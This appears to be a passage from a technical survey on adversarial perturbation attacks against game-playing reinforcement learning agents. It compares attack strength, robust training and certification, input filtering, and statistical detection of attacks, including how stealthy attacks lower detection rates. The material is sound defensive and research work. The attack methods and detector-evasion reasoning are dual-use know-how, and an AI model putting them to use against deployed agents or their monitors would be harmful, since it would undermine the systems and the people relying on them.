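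In many of these cases, FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN agents most of all, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The paper doesn't explain why.

Percentage drops in return are easy to misread in Pong, where the return is the agent's score minus its opponent's and can be negative. A 50% drop from a perfect 21 leaves a return of 10.5, which still means winning by about 21 to 10. A 100% drop leaves a return of 0, which means the two sides score equally, and a complete defeat is a 200% drop.

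Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested FGSM and universal perturbations on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, varying ε from 0 to 0.01. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores a point per crossing. They trained an agent for each game with DQN, PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C, and averaged each return over ten episodes.

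To build one, they recorded a single episode and kept the states in which the agent's choice mattered most. They went through these states in turn, and whenever the current pattern failed to flip the action, they added the smallest change that did and trimmed the result back to the budget. They stopped when the pattern flipped the action in 95% of the recorded states. The UAP-S version has a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the stack, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four.

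Random noise of the same size, used as a control, caused no significant drop, as the linear model predicts. FGSM did the most damage. UAP-S came second in almost every case and cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of game and algorithm once ε reached 0.004. UAP-O needed an ε of about 0.006 to be effective. This order fits the formula with $f$, because a pattern that has to work on every frame can't match each frame's gradient, and UAP-O has the least freedom of the three.

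At ε = 0.01, every attack wiped out the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Tekgul and Marchal don't explain this exception, but that agent's flip thresholds may have been higher.

For the DQN agents they also published results at larger budgets, and these show the level part of the curve:

| ε | Pong, FGSM | Pong, UAP-S | Pong, UAP-O | Freeway, FGSM | Freeway, UAP-S | Freeway, UAP-O |
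|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.02 | −19.9 | −20.8 | −20.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Increasing the budget fivefold barely helped the attacker. In a few cells the agent did slightly better at a larger ε. These differences are about the size of the variation between episodes, but they could be real, since FGSM's gradient becomes less reliable as its single step gets longer. A larger budget is sure to help only the best possible attack.

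Tekgul and Marchal repeated the sweep on Walker2d and Humanoid, two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo in which a simulated body has to walk. The attacks needed an ε of about 0.2 to be effective, but that value isn't comparable to the Atari ones. The agent receives measurements of its own body instead of an image, so there are far fewer inputs whose small changes can add up. The attack was also less direct, because it lowered the critic's estimate of how well the agent was doing, and a lower estimate doesn't necessarily lead the agent to choose a worse action.

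Attacks that learn to plan ahead should do more damage than FGSM at the same ε. Sun and colleagues built such an attack, called PA-AD. One component learns by trial and error how to shift the agent's action probabilities, and another computes a perturbation that produces that shift. In their own tests on Atari and MuJoCo, PA-AD beat earlier attacks, and in many environments it did so with very small budgets.

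Later retests on Pong were less favorable to PA-AD. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, PA-AD drove a DQN agent's score to −21.0, but it drove TRPO and PPO agents only to about −10, while plain FGSM drove them to −20.5 and −19.6. The paper proposes a rival attack, so its baselines may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. An attack that is optimal in theory still has to be trained, and if it is trained poorly, it can do less damage than FGSM's single gradient step.

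### Agents that remember what they have seen

The agents discussed so far choose each action from only the last four frames. A *world-model* agent learns to predict how its environment will develop and keeps a running internal state that summarizes everything it has observed, so one altered frame is only one of many that contribute to that state. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, a well-known world-model agent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 (24 grey levels, or about 0.094). This is nearly a hundred times the budget of 0.001 that often halved the return in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

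They started the attack at step 200 of episodes that ran for 1,000 steps, and averaged over five episodes with different random seeds. Their strongest attack lowered the return as follows:

- in Pong, from 21 to 3;
- in walker walk, a simulated walking task, from 952 to 704;
- in Crafter, a survival game that rewards the player for unlocking achievements, from 10.1 to 7.1.

Even the Pong agent still won on points. Wang and colleagues report an 85.7% drop in its score, but the drop covers 43% of the full scale from +21 to −21. The agent's running score levelled off near 3 after the attack began, so from then on it scored about as many points as it conceded.

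A universal perturbation in the style of Tekgul and Marchal only lowered DreamerV3's return from 21 to 18, although the same kind of perturbation had lowered a DQN's to −21 at ε = 0.01. The smaller images can't explain the difference, because DreamerV3 receives 12,288 values per frame, a little under half of the DQN's input, but the budget used against it was more than nine times as large.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the internal state averaging out perturbations that change from frame to frame. Their own attack collects 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward and extracts the 32 patterns that account for most of them. During play, it uses only mixtures of these patterns, changing the mixture smoothly over time.

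On the walking task this reduced the return by 26.1%, or by 26.8% with the smoothing turned off. A search over all pixels with the same ε reduced it by 12.6%, and mixtures of 32 random patterns by 6.9%. The choice of patterns therefore seems to matter much more than the smoothing, though reusing the same 32 patterns already makes successive perturbations similar.

The unrestricted search did half as much damage as the restricted one, even though it could have produced every restricted perturbation. It searched for the perturbation that most lowered the agent's estimate in the current frame, but the drop in that estimate is evidently a poor guide to the drop in the final score.

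The study also measured how far each attack shifted the agent's action probabilities, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang and colleagues' bound limits the damage that a given shift can do, but below that limit the size of the shift predicts very little about the damage. On the walking task, PA-AD caused the largest shift, 1.35, and reduced the agent's return by 17.4%, while Wang and colleagues' attack caused a shift of 1.13 and reduced the return by 26.1%. The contrast was much greater in Crafter, where an attack called DAPGD shifted the policy by 1.96 and reduced the return by 9.9%, while Wang and colleagues' attack shifted it by 0.33 and reduced the return by 29.7%.

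### Why very small budgets fail

Wang and colleagues chose a budget of 24/255 because a much larger one looks obvious and a much smaller one "barely degrades the agent". They report no other budgets, so we don't know how this agent's return falls between 0 and 24 grey levels. The claim that a much smaller budget does little damage is wrong as a general statement about game-playing agents, or at least needs a number. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a quarter of a grey level was often plenty to degrade undefended agents. "Very small" has to mean small compared with the particular agent's flip thresholds, which robust training can raise considerably.

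Below the thresholds, an attack fails because the agent keeps choosing the same actions. Just above the lowest threshold, it can still fail by flipping decisions that don't affect the score. In Pong, two buttons move the paddle up, so a well-trained DQN should give them almost the same value. A switch between them will therefore often be the first flip that a growing budget can achieve, and the paddle still moves up.

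FGSM makes the problem worse. With the cross-entropy loss, it pushes towards each alternative in proportion to the probability the agent already gives it, so it pushes most strongly towards the near-duplicate of the preferred action. Counting flipped actions can therefore overstate the damage, and the 95% target in Tekgul and Marchal's procedure counts every change of action equally. Lin and colleagues' attack mostly avoids this problem by aiming for the agent's least preferred action, though its threshold is higher.

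A budget that is large enough for an attacker with the network's weights can also be far too small for one who has to use a substitute agent, because the substitute's gradient agrees only partly with the target's. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, FGSM lowered a Pong DQN's score from 19.83 to −20.31 when it used the target's own gradients, but only to 18.38 when it used a substitute's. The second loss, about 1.5 points, is close to the ordinary variation between runs. FGSM did just as badly against the paper's A3C, TRPO and PPO agents, which all stayed within a point of their normal scores.

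For the DQN agents in two games, the effect of a larger budget on average return depends heavily on the game and the attack. EDGE here is an attack that solves an optimization problem for each perturbation. AAT, the paper's own method, is a neural network that generates perturbations from the game's recent history.

| Attack | Pong, white-box | Pong, black-box | Breakout, white-box | Breakout, black-box |
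|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.83 | 19.83 | 355.83 | 355.83 |
| FGSM | −20.31 | 18.38 | 34.30 | 118.32 |
| PA-AD | −21.00 | −10.31 | 46.35 | 98.48 |
| EDGE | −19.36 | −9.22 | 43.26 | 56.88 |
| AAT | −20.96 | −18.34 | 6.56 | 28.32 |

In Pong, FGSM's perturbations transferred badly from the substitute, although the other three attacks transferred reasonably well. In Breakout, FGSM still removed two thirds of the score through a substitute. According to the paper, FGSM transferred badly in Pong because the substitute's gradients don't line up with the way the target makes decisions, and because the perturbations fit peculiarities of the substitute too closely. The paper doesn't state FGSM's budget, which is an important omission because a larger ε might have made the attack work.

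Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a larger budget might make up for knowing less about the target. They too found that attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less. Perturbations from another agent trained with the same algorithm did less damage than those from the target itself, and those from an agent trained with a different algorithm did even less. In most games, however, even the weakest of these attacks lowered the return significantly, especially at larger values of ε. By the formula, a substitute that gets 60% of the gradient's weight right needs five times the budget to do the same damage as the target's own gradient.

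Huang and colleagues' agents also all used the same network architecture, whereas the substitutes in the 2026 paper used different architectures from their targets. This probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of results.

Huang and colleagues found that perturbations with an ℓ1 limit lost little of their effect in most cases, even when the target agent was trained with a different algorithm from the agent used to design them. This is probably because such perturbations can draw a second ball on the Pong screen, and any agent that has learned the game has to react to a ball, whereas a faint pattern of ±0.001 exploits the weights of one particular network.

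## How defences raise the smallest budget that does damage

An attack does no harm until ε exceeds some of the agent's flip thresholds, so a defender can try to raise them. Each threshold depends on the preferred action's lead over the alternatives and how steeply a perturbation reduces that lead, so training can widen the lead or make it less sensitive to perturbations. The defender can also clean each observation before the agent sees it, without changing the network.

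### Training the agent to keep its action

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the agent while it learns. Behzadan and Munir tried this on DQN agents in 2017. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes their method as periodically adding perturbed observations to the stored experience from which a DQN learns, with perturbations chosen to maximize the error in the network's value estimates. Their Pong agent's score under attack rose from −21 to −5. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the method against a ten-step PGD attack, the Pong agent scored −21 again, and its score without an attack was down to 10.1.

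Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a state $s$ in which the agent prefers action $a^*$, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\,\max_{a \ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

Here $Q$ is the network's estimated value, $B(s)$ contains every observation within ε of the true one in the ℓ∞ norm, and $c$ is a small positive constant. The inner part finds the observation in $B(s)$ at which another action's value is highest relative to that of $a^*$. If that action has a higher value than $a^*$, the penalty is positive. If $a^*$ leads by less than $c$, the penalty still trains the network to widen the lead. Once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ everywhere in $B(s)$, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training.

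In the earlier Pong example, "up" leads "down" by 0.2 and the slope totals 50. At ε = 1/255, the worst perturbation shrinks the lead to 0.004, so the agent still moves up. With $c = 0.05$, training continues until the lead reaches 0.246, the slope falls to about 38, or both change by smaller amounts. The network's values must also predict real returns, which limits how far it can widen the lead, so much of the change presumably comes from a flatter slope.

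The hard part is finding the worst observation in the ball. One version of SA-DQN searches for it with PGD, which can miss it. The other uses a convex relaxation, which tracks the whole ball through the network layer by layer to compute upper and lower bounds on each action's value. These bounds may be too wide, but they always contain the true values.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their agents at ε = 1/255, which is one grey level. The table gives returns, averaged over 50 episodes, without an attack and under ten-step PGD. In BankHeist, the player drives a getaway car and robs banks.

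| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Adversarial training, half the frames attacked | 10.1 → −21.0 | 25.4 → 0.0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 → 21.0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-DQN with relaxation | 21.0 → 21.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

Against the relaxation version, they also tried PGD with 50 steps, and the returns fell no further.

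### What a certificate covers

The relaxation can also prove that an action is safe. Suppose its limits for one Pong frame show that, for every observation in the ball, the value of "up" is at least 0.62 and the value of "down" is at most 0.58. Then no perturbation within ε can make the agent choose "down". This proof, called a certificate, holds against every attack, including white-box attacks and attacks not yet invented, but only for that frame, that norm and budgets up to that ε.

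The *action certification rate* is the share of the agent's actions during play that have such a certificate. For SA-DQN with relaxation, the rate was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

A rate of 100% also protects the score. If the attacker can't change the first action, the game reaches the same second state as it would have without the attack. The attacker can't change the action there either, and so on to the end of the episode. This argument holds only if every action is certified. In BankHeist, 1.6% of actions were uncertified, and changing one of them could take the game into states that the agent never visited in the test, where nobody has checked the certificates. Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot certify a return for most tasks.

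A low certification rate doesn't show that an agent is weak. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 44,638 without an attack and 44,678 under 50-step PGD, although more than half of its actions had no certificate. The PGD-trained Pong agent had a certification rate of zero and still scored 21 under attack. In the example above, the certificate would have failed if the relaxation's upper limit for "down" had been 0.65, even if no real perturbation could raise the value that far. The certificates give a lower bound on an agent's robustness, and the strongest attack tried so far gives an upper bound.

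### Beyond the training budget

Tekgul and colleagues downloaded Zhang and colleagues' robust agents for Pong and Freeway and attacked them at larger budgets. Without an attack, the agents scored 21.0 in Pong and 30.0 in Freeway, which matches the relaxation version. Tekgul and colleagues tested FGSM, the two universal perturbations (UAP-S and UAP-O), and OSFW, which averages the gradients from the start of an episode and adds the resulting pattern to all later frames. They also tested a variant of OSFW that reuses one such pattern in every episode. The table gives the range of average returns across these attacks.

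| ε | Multiple of the training budget | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | −14.6 to −21.0 | 29.4 to 30.0 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | −20.6 to −21.0 | 20.9 to 21.1 |

The Pong agent lost no points at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and almost every point at 0.02. In the model with five decisions per rally, a return of −14.6 means the attack flips about a quarter of the decisions, and −20.6 means it flips more than half. At 0.01 the attack flipped almost no decisions that mattered, so a large share of the agent's flip thresholds must lie between 0.01 and 0.02.

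The form of the penalty helps to explain this. Ordinary training leaves some thresholds very low and others high. SA-DQN raises the low ones, but only until $a^*$ leads by $c$ throughout the ball, which happens at a threshold of about 0.005 in the worked example. Many thresholds therefore end up close together, a little above the training budget, and a growing ε passes them at almost the same time. The effect is larger in Pong because one wrong decision can lose a rally.

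The real agent had a larger margin than the example, since it withstood attacks at two and a half times its training budget. This is probably a by-product of the relaxation. Its limits are too wide, so an agent that satisfies them has a larger true margin than the penalty required. No certificate covers that extra margin, though, and Tekgul and colleagues didn't try PGD or a learned attack at 0.01.

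At a budget of 0.02, FGSM was the weakest attack on the robust Pong agent, lowering its score to −14.6, while the universal perturbations lowered it to −20.6. Against undefended agents, the order was usually reversed. Robust training flattens the loss around the original observation, where FGSM measures the gradient, so that gradient may be a poor guide to what happens further away.

The comparison with Tekgul and colleagues' undefended agents is imperfect because the robust agents see one frame at a time instead of four. They have a quarter as many inputs, so in the linear model the same ε has a quarter of the effect. Using a single frame also makes UAP-S and UAP-O the same attack. Training still explains most of the robust agents' resistance, given that Zhang and colleagues' own undefended agents collapsed at 1/255.

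Freeway is more forgiving. The right action is "up" most of the time, so a network can more easily keep its choice stable, and a wrong move delays the chicken but doesn't give an opponent a point. At ε = 0.05, every attack left the robust agent with about 21 crossings. This similarity suggests that the agent was following one fixed policy, perhaps walking straight up regardless of the traffic. Such a policy would still score far better than the undefended agent, which made almost no crossings.

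### Cleaning the input

Median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. It removes a single bright pixel, because that pixel is never the middle value. The grain from FGSM is harder to remove. On an evenly grey background, FGSM moves every pixel up or down by ε, so the median is also off by ε, but the filter can reverse the direction of a pixel's change. With a 3 × 3 window and signs that vary independently from pixel to pixel, a pixel keeps its intended sign 64% of the time. By the formula for imperfect gradients, this raises the flip threshold by a factor of about 3.7. If neighbouring pixels all move in the same direction, the filter changes almost nothing.

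Reconstruction goes further and replaces the whole picture. MimicDiffusion uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images, to rebuild the observation without the perturbation. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested both methods in Pong, along with adversarial training and Zhang and colleagues' regularization. These are the DQN agent's scores:

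| Attack | Adversarial training | Zhang and colleagues' regularization | Median filter | MimicDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 18.88 | 18.18 | 19.48 |
| FGSM | 16.08 | 17.38 | 17.65 | 18.74 |
| EDGE | 10.12 | 13.42 | 16.70 | 16.98 |
| PA-AD | −4.67 | −1.41 | 9.43 | 13.57 |
| AAT | −10.21 | −8.21 | 2.97 | 5.43 |

With the filter, the agent scored 17.65 under FGSM but only 2.97 under AAT, the paper's learned attack, which is still a win by about 21 to 18. AAT's network builds its perturbations with deconvolution layers, which expand a coarse pattern into a full image, so neighbouring pixels probably change together. A median filter does not remove that kind of change.

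As far as the paper shows, the attacks in this table did not share a budget. It gives a limit only for AAT, an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, and reports that the other attacks changed the frames more visibly. If that is right, a larger budget can't explain AAT's lead. But we can't work out from the table how far filtering raises the smallest damaging ε, because that would require testing the same attack at several budgets.

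The FGSM row is also hard to interpret because the paper's account of the defence tests doesn't specify whether the attacker had the agent's weights. If the attacker used a substitute network, the score of 17.65 with a filter shows no benefit, since the undefended DQN scored 18.38 under that attack. If the attacker had the weights, the filter raised the agent's score from −20.31 to 17.65. The EDGE row is more reliable evidence because EDGE drove the undefended agent below −9 in both settings.

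The regularized agents may have scored low because AAT's perturbations were well outside the ball in which the regularization penalty applies. If the paper trained these agents at the usual 1/255, the largest perturbation in their training had an ℓ2 size of 168/255, or 0.66. AAT's limit is more than twice that, and an ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels.

Filtering may not beat robust training in general. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for perturbations that survive it, and the paper describes no such attack. The filter can also remove real detail, which matters in Pong because the ball is so small.

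### The cost in unattacked return

Robust training can make an agent play worse when nobody is attacking it. Without an attack, the certified Freeway agent makes 30 crossings, compared with 34 for the undefended agent. The loss is about 6% in BankHeist, and there is none in Pong.

Whether the certified agent is worth the loss of four crossings in normal play depends on how often attacks happen. PGD at 1/255 reduces the undefended agent's score to zero, so the certified agent has the better average once more than 12% of games are attacked. The PGD-trained agent loses only a tenth of a crossing in normal play and still makes 23.7 under attack. The certified agent has a better average than the PGD-trained one only if more than 38% of games are attacked, though of these two only the certified agent has a guarantee.

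Robust training doesn't always lower an agent's score when there is no attack. In Humanoid, two versions of Zhang and colleagues' robust PPO scored 6,624 and 6,401, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. The researchers suggest that the penalty helps with a task that is already hard to train.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that, in principle, a defence need not reduce an agent's performance when there is no attacker. They assume that a small perturbation to a game frame almost never changes which action is best. If moving up is right in the true frame, it is still right when each pixel differs by at most one grey level. They set aside the few states where this fails and prove that, in the rest, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy under attack. This doesn't contradict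 Zhang and colleagues' three-state game, where the two policies conflict, because there the attacker may replace any state with any other. Li and colleagues' assumption is very plausible at one grey level per pixel. It becomes less plausible as the budget grows, and it fails once an attacker can erase the ball and draw it somewhere else.

Li and colleagues blame agents' vulnerability on the way they are usually trained, which would mean that the four lost crossings in Freeway come from the training method and not from the game. Ordinary training reduces the *average* error of the network's values, so a network can be accurate on nearly every frame and badly wrong on a few nearby ones, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Their method, CAR-DQN, instead reduces an approximation of the largest error.

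The developer sets the trade-off through the weight λ on the robustness penalty. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0.003 to 1.0. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust λ during training. The developer sets a minimum return under the worst attack, and λ rises while the agent's return is below this minimum and falls once it is above. A minimum return is easier to choose sensibly than a weight, although the method can only estimate the worst-case return.

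### Robust training since 2025

Most newer methods also use a penalty, but in a different form. RADIAL minimizes an upper limit on the training loss over all allowed perturbations, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose worst-case return is high. Researchers had noticed that adding Zhang and colleagues' penalty to either method made agents more robust. Andam and colleagues explain why by proving new limits on the loss of return under attack. Each limit contains the RADIAL or WocaR-RL term plus a multiple of the shift in policy that Zhang and colleagues penalize.

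They also correct the bound from Zhang and colleagues. The constant should be $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, which gives 20,000 in the earlier example instead of 19,802. More usefully, they multiply this constant by the average policy shift over the states the agent visits, instead of the largest shift in any state. For a DQN, that average is the share of decisions an attack can flip, with early steps counting for more. One vulnerable state therefore no longer makes the bound useless, although it is still very loose.

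A penalty that keeps the policy steady may not protect the agent against stronger attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) concludes that methods of this type did not withstand them, and AAT's results in Pong suggest the same. Another method, ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training an adversary. It works poorly on inputs as large as Atari frames, and it is slower than adding a penalty because it needs extra games played under attack.

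Plain adversarial training has also had some success outside Atari. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied it to PPO agents that find routes across a grid. Agents that combined it with a smoothing-based method succeeded more often than undefended agents at every budget tested under FGSM, PGD and random noise, and adversarial training alone did about as well. In one episode under FGSM at ε = 0.20, the undefended agents reached one of four goals and the trained agents reached all four. That ε on a small grid isn't comparable to the same value on a screen of pixels.

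The sudden collapse in Pong raises the question of which budget to train at. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents fine-tuned against perturbations whose size is constant, random or adapted during training. It then tests each agent at a range of ℓ2 magnitudes, which would reveal any sudden drop in performance.

For Atari, the test by Li and colleagues is the closest match to that of Tekgul and colleagues. They trained at a budget of 1/255 and tested at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 in four games. The largest budget, 5/255, is about 0.0196, almost exactly where the older Pong agent collapsed. CAR-DQN did not perform best in every case, as RADIAL did better in RoadRunner at the larger budgets.

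The best Atari defences are therefore reliable at one grey level, where some agents have certificates for every action, but it is uncertain how well they hold up at around five. Even at small budgets, an agent that resists PGD may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz (2023), who found that leading robust agents, including Zhang and colleagues', remained vulnerable to perturbations in directions that don't depend on the agent's own policy.

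## How a larger budget makes an attack easier to detect

A perturbation large enough to change the agent's actions also leaves evidence, and a larger one leaves more. How fast the evidence grows with ε depends on what the defender measures and for how long. The same perturbation may be almost undetectable in one frame but obvious when repeated through a whole match.

### Detection as a test between two hypotheses

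To decide whether there is an attack, a detector computes a number from the data, such as a measure of how grainy the picture is, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The false alarm rate α is the share of cases without an attack that raise an alarm, and the miss rate β is the share of attacks that don't. The detection rate is 1 − β. Raising the threshold lowers α and raises β. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that always raises the alarm has a detection rate of 100%.

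Alarms are also less reliable when attacks are rare. Suppose one episode in 100 is attacked, and the detector flags 90% of attacked episodes and 3% of the others. In 10,000 episodes, it raises 90 correct alarms and 297 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four is correct.

The best test for an attack divides the probability of the data under an attack by their probability without one. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer attacks. When the measurements are independent, the logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the ratios at each step.

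Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply this theory to observation attacks. They measure how detectable an attack is by its KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_x P_0(x)\,\ln\frac{P_0(x)}{P_1(x)},$$

where $P_0(x)$ is the probability that the agent sees $x$ when nobody is attacking, and $P_1(x)$ is the same probability under attack. The formula works for any quantity that a defender can monitor. If an agent normally presses "up" 90% of the time and "down" 10%, and an attack changes this to 80% and 20%, then $D$ is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 per action. If the attack changes the split to 70% and 30%, $D$ is 0.116. Doubling the shift has roughly tripled the divergence.

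The divergence limits every possible test, including those that nobody has invented yet:

$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D.$$

The left side is itself a KL divergence, between how often the alarm goes off without an attack and how often it goes off with one. If $D$ is zero, the two frequencies have to be equal, so α = 1 − β and the two error rates sum to one. A detector with a 3% false alarm rate then catches 3% of attacks, just as it would if it raised alarms at random. (Franzmeyer and colleagues put both error rates at one half in this case, but that is only one of the possibilities.)

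A large perturbation can produce zero divergence. Suppose a one-step game has two equally likely starting positions and the attacker always shows the agent the wrong one. The agent still sees each position half the time, so it can't detect the attack from its observations alone, even if the attack changes the image completely.

### How evidence builds up over an episode

In this invented example, a defender monitors one number per step, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when there is no attack. An attack raises the mean by an amount proportional to ε. The readings are independent, and the defender adds them up at the end of a 1,000-step episode.

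Without an attack, the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √1000, or 31.6. To limit false alarms to 3% of episodes, the defender sets the threshold at 1.88 standard deviations, or 59.5. An attack that shifts each reading by 0.1 raises the expected total to 100, and the total then passes the threshold 90% of the time.

| Relative ε | Shift per step, in standard deviations | KL divergence per step | KL divergence over 1,000 steps | Detection rate | Upper limit from the KL bound |
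|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 20 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

If the readings follow a normal distribution, the KL divergence per step is half the square of the shift, so doubling ε quadruples the evidence from each step. The last column shows the highest detection rate the bound allows. Summing the readings is already the best test here, so the bound is correct but fairly loose.

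In this example, an attacker who lowers ε mostly delays detection. At a shift of 0.1, a test with a 3% false alarm rate catches less than 4% of attacks from one step, 19% from 100 steps, and 90% from 1,000. The number of steps needed to reach 90% is about 10 divided by the square of the shift, so halving ε quadruples it. A Pong agent makes 15 decisions a second, so reaching 90% takes about a minute at a shift of 0.1, over four minutes at 0.05, and about 18 minutes at 0.025.

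A test that waits until step 1,000 is of little use to someone who wants to stop the attack during the game. The usual alternative is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which updates a running total at every step:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest reading and $k$ is an allowance, usually half the shift the defender wants to catch. Without an attack, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. Under attack, the readings exceed the allowance on average, so the total climbs until it passes the alarm threshold. The total can never fall below zero, so a long quiet stretch cannot build up a negative total that would mask a later attack.

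With $k$ = 0.05 in the invented example, a shift of 0.1 raises the total by 0.05 a step on average, so it passes a threshold of 40 after roughly 800 steps. A shift of 0.2 raises it by 0.15 a step, so the alarm comes after about 270 steps. The defender sets the threshold by choosing what rate of false alarms to accept, and Franzmeyer and colleagues accepted a rate of 3%.

Two of the example's assumptions rarely hold in a game. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so their readings are seldom independent. If every ten steps provide only one independent reading, 1,000 steps provide 100, and the detection rate at a shift of 0.1 drops from 90% to 19%. The shift in the reading may also not be proportional to ε. If the defender measures the variance of the picture's grain, independent noise of size ε adds ε² to it. Doubling ε then quadruples the shift and increases the evidence sixteenfold.

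### Single frames

In Atari games, a defender can sometimes detect a perturbation of any size from a single frame. The frames have no sensor noise because they don't come from a camera. If the software stores each processed frame in 8 bits and then rescales it to run from 0 to 1, every clean value is a multiple of 1/255. A perturbation smaller than one grey level produces values between these multiples, which never occur in normal play. To pass this check, the attacker has to change pixels by whole grey levels. The check would be useless with a real camera because noise already varies each pixel by more than one level.

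Researchers have mostly tested learned detectors, which look for less exact signs. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested two of them on 1,000 attacked observations per attack. EPS-AD probes each observation with several perturbations of its own and measures how far the resulting scores lie from those of natural images. LR, or layer regression, exploits the fact that an attack disturbs some layers of a neural network more than others. These are the detection rates per observation in Pong:

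| Attack | EPS-AD | LR |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kos and Song's value-guided attack | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Strategically timed attack | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| EDGE | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| PA-AD | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| AAT | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 0.43 | 0.34 |

AdvRL-GAN, like the paper's own attack, AAT, relies on a trained neural network. With 1,000 observations, sampling error is about 0.02, so the two attacks' detection rates are effectively tied. FGSM is much easier to detect than either. It was also easy to detect in the other two games, where EPS-AD detected it at rates of 0.87 in Seaquest and 0.79 in Q\*bert. AdvRL-GAN lost much of its advantage over FGSM in those games, with rates of 0.65 and 0.56.

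The paper presents these results as evidence that AAT evades detection, but it does not report FGSM's budget or the size of the perturbations AAT actually used. AAT's training penalized large perturbations, so AAT may have used less than its ℓ2 limit of 1.5, while FGSM left visible noise in its frames. The gap between 0.83 and 0.45 could therefore come from the method, the size of the perturbation, or both.

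The other missing number is the false alarm rate, and without it a detection rate of 0.45 doesn't show how stealthy AAT is. If the false alarm rate is 5% per observation, a defender could look at ten observations and raise the alarm when the detector flags at least three. If the observations are independent, this rule would catch AAT 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Ten decisions take two thirds of a second in Pong, so AAT would hardly be stealthy. If the false alarm rate is instead 40% per observation, the defender would need around 1,000 independent observations to catch AAT 90% of the time, because 40% and 45% differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

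### The sequence of actions

A defender can ignore the picture and watch what the agent does. In ordinary play, an agent's next action depends on its last one in a fairly regular way, and an attack that keeps flipping decisions disturbs that pattern. Tekgul and Marchal use this in a detector called AD3, the Action Distribution Divergence Detector. It works as follows in Pong:

1. The agent plays 12 episodes in a safe setting. AD3 records every action and estimates the probability of each action given the one before.
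2. The agent plays 24 more safe episodes. AD3 measures the KL divergence between each episode's action pattern and the one it has learned, and takes the highest value as its threshold.
3. During real play, AD3 ignores the first 400 steps, because a pattern estimated from only a few actions is unreliable and looks abnormal even without an attack.
4. It then updates the divergence at every step, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a window of 200 steps.

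If a new unattacked episode resembles the 24 that set the threshold, its peak has a 1 in 25 chance of exceeding all of theirs. The false alarm rate is therefore roughly 4%, and the extra margin should lower it further.

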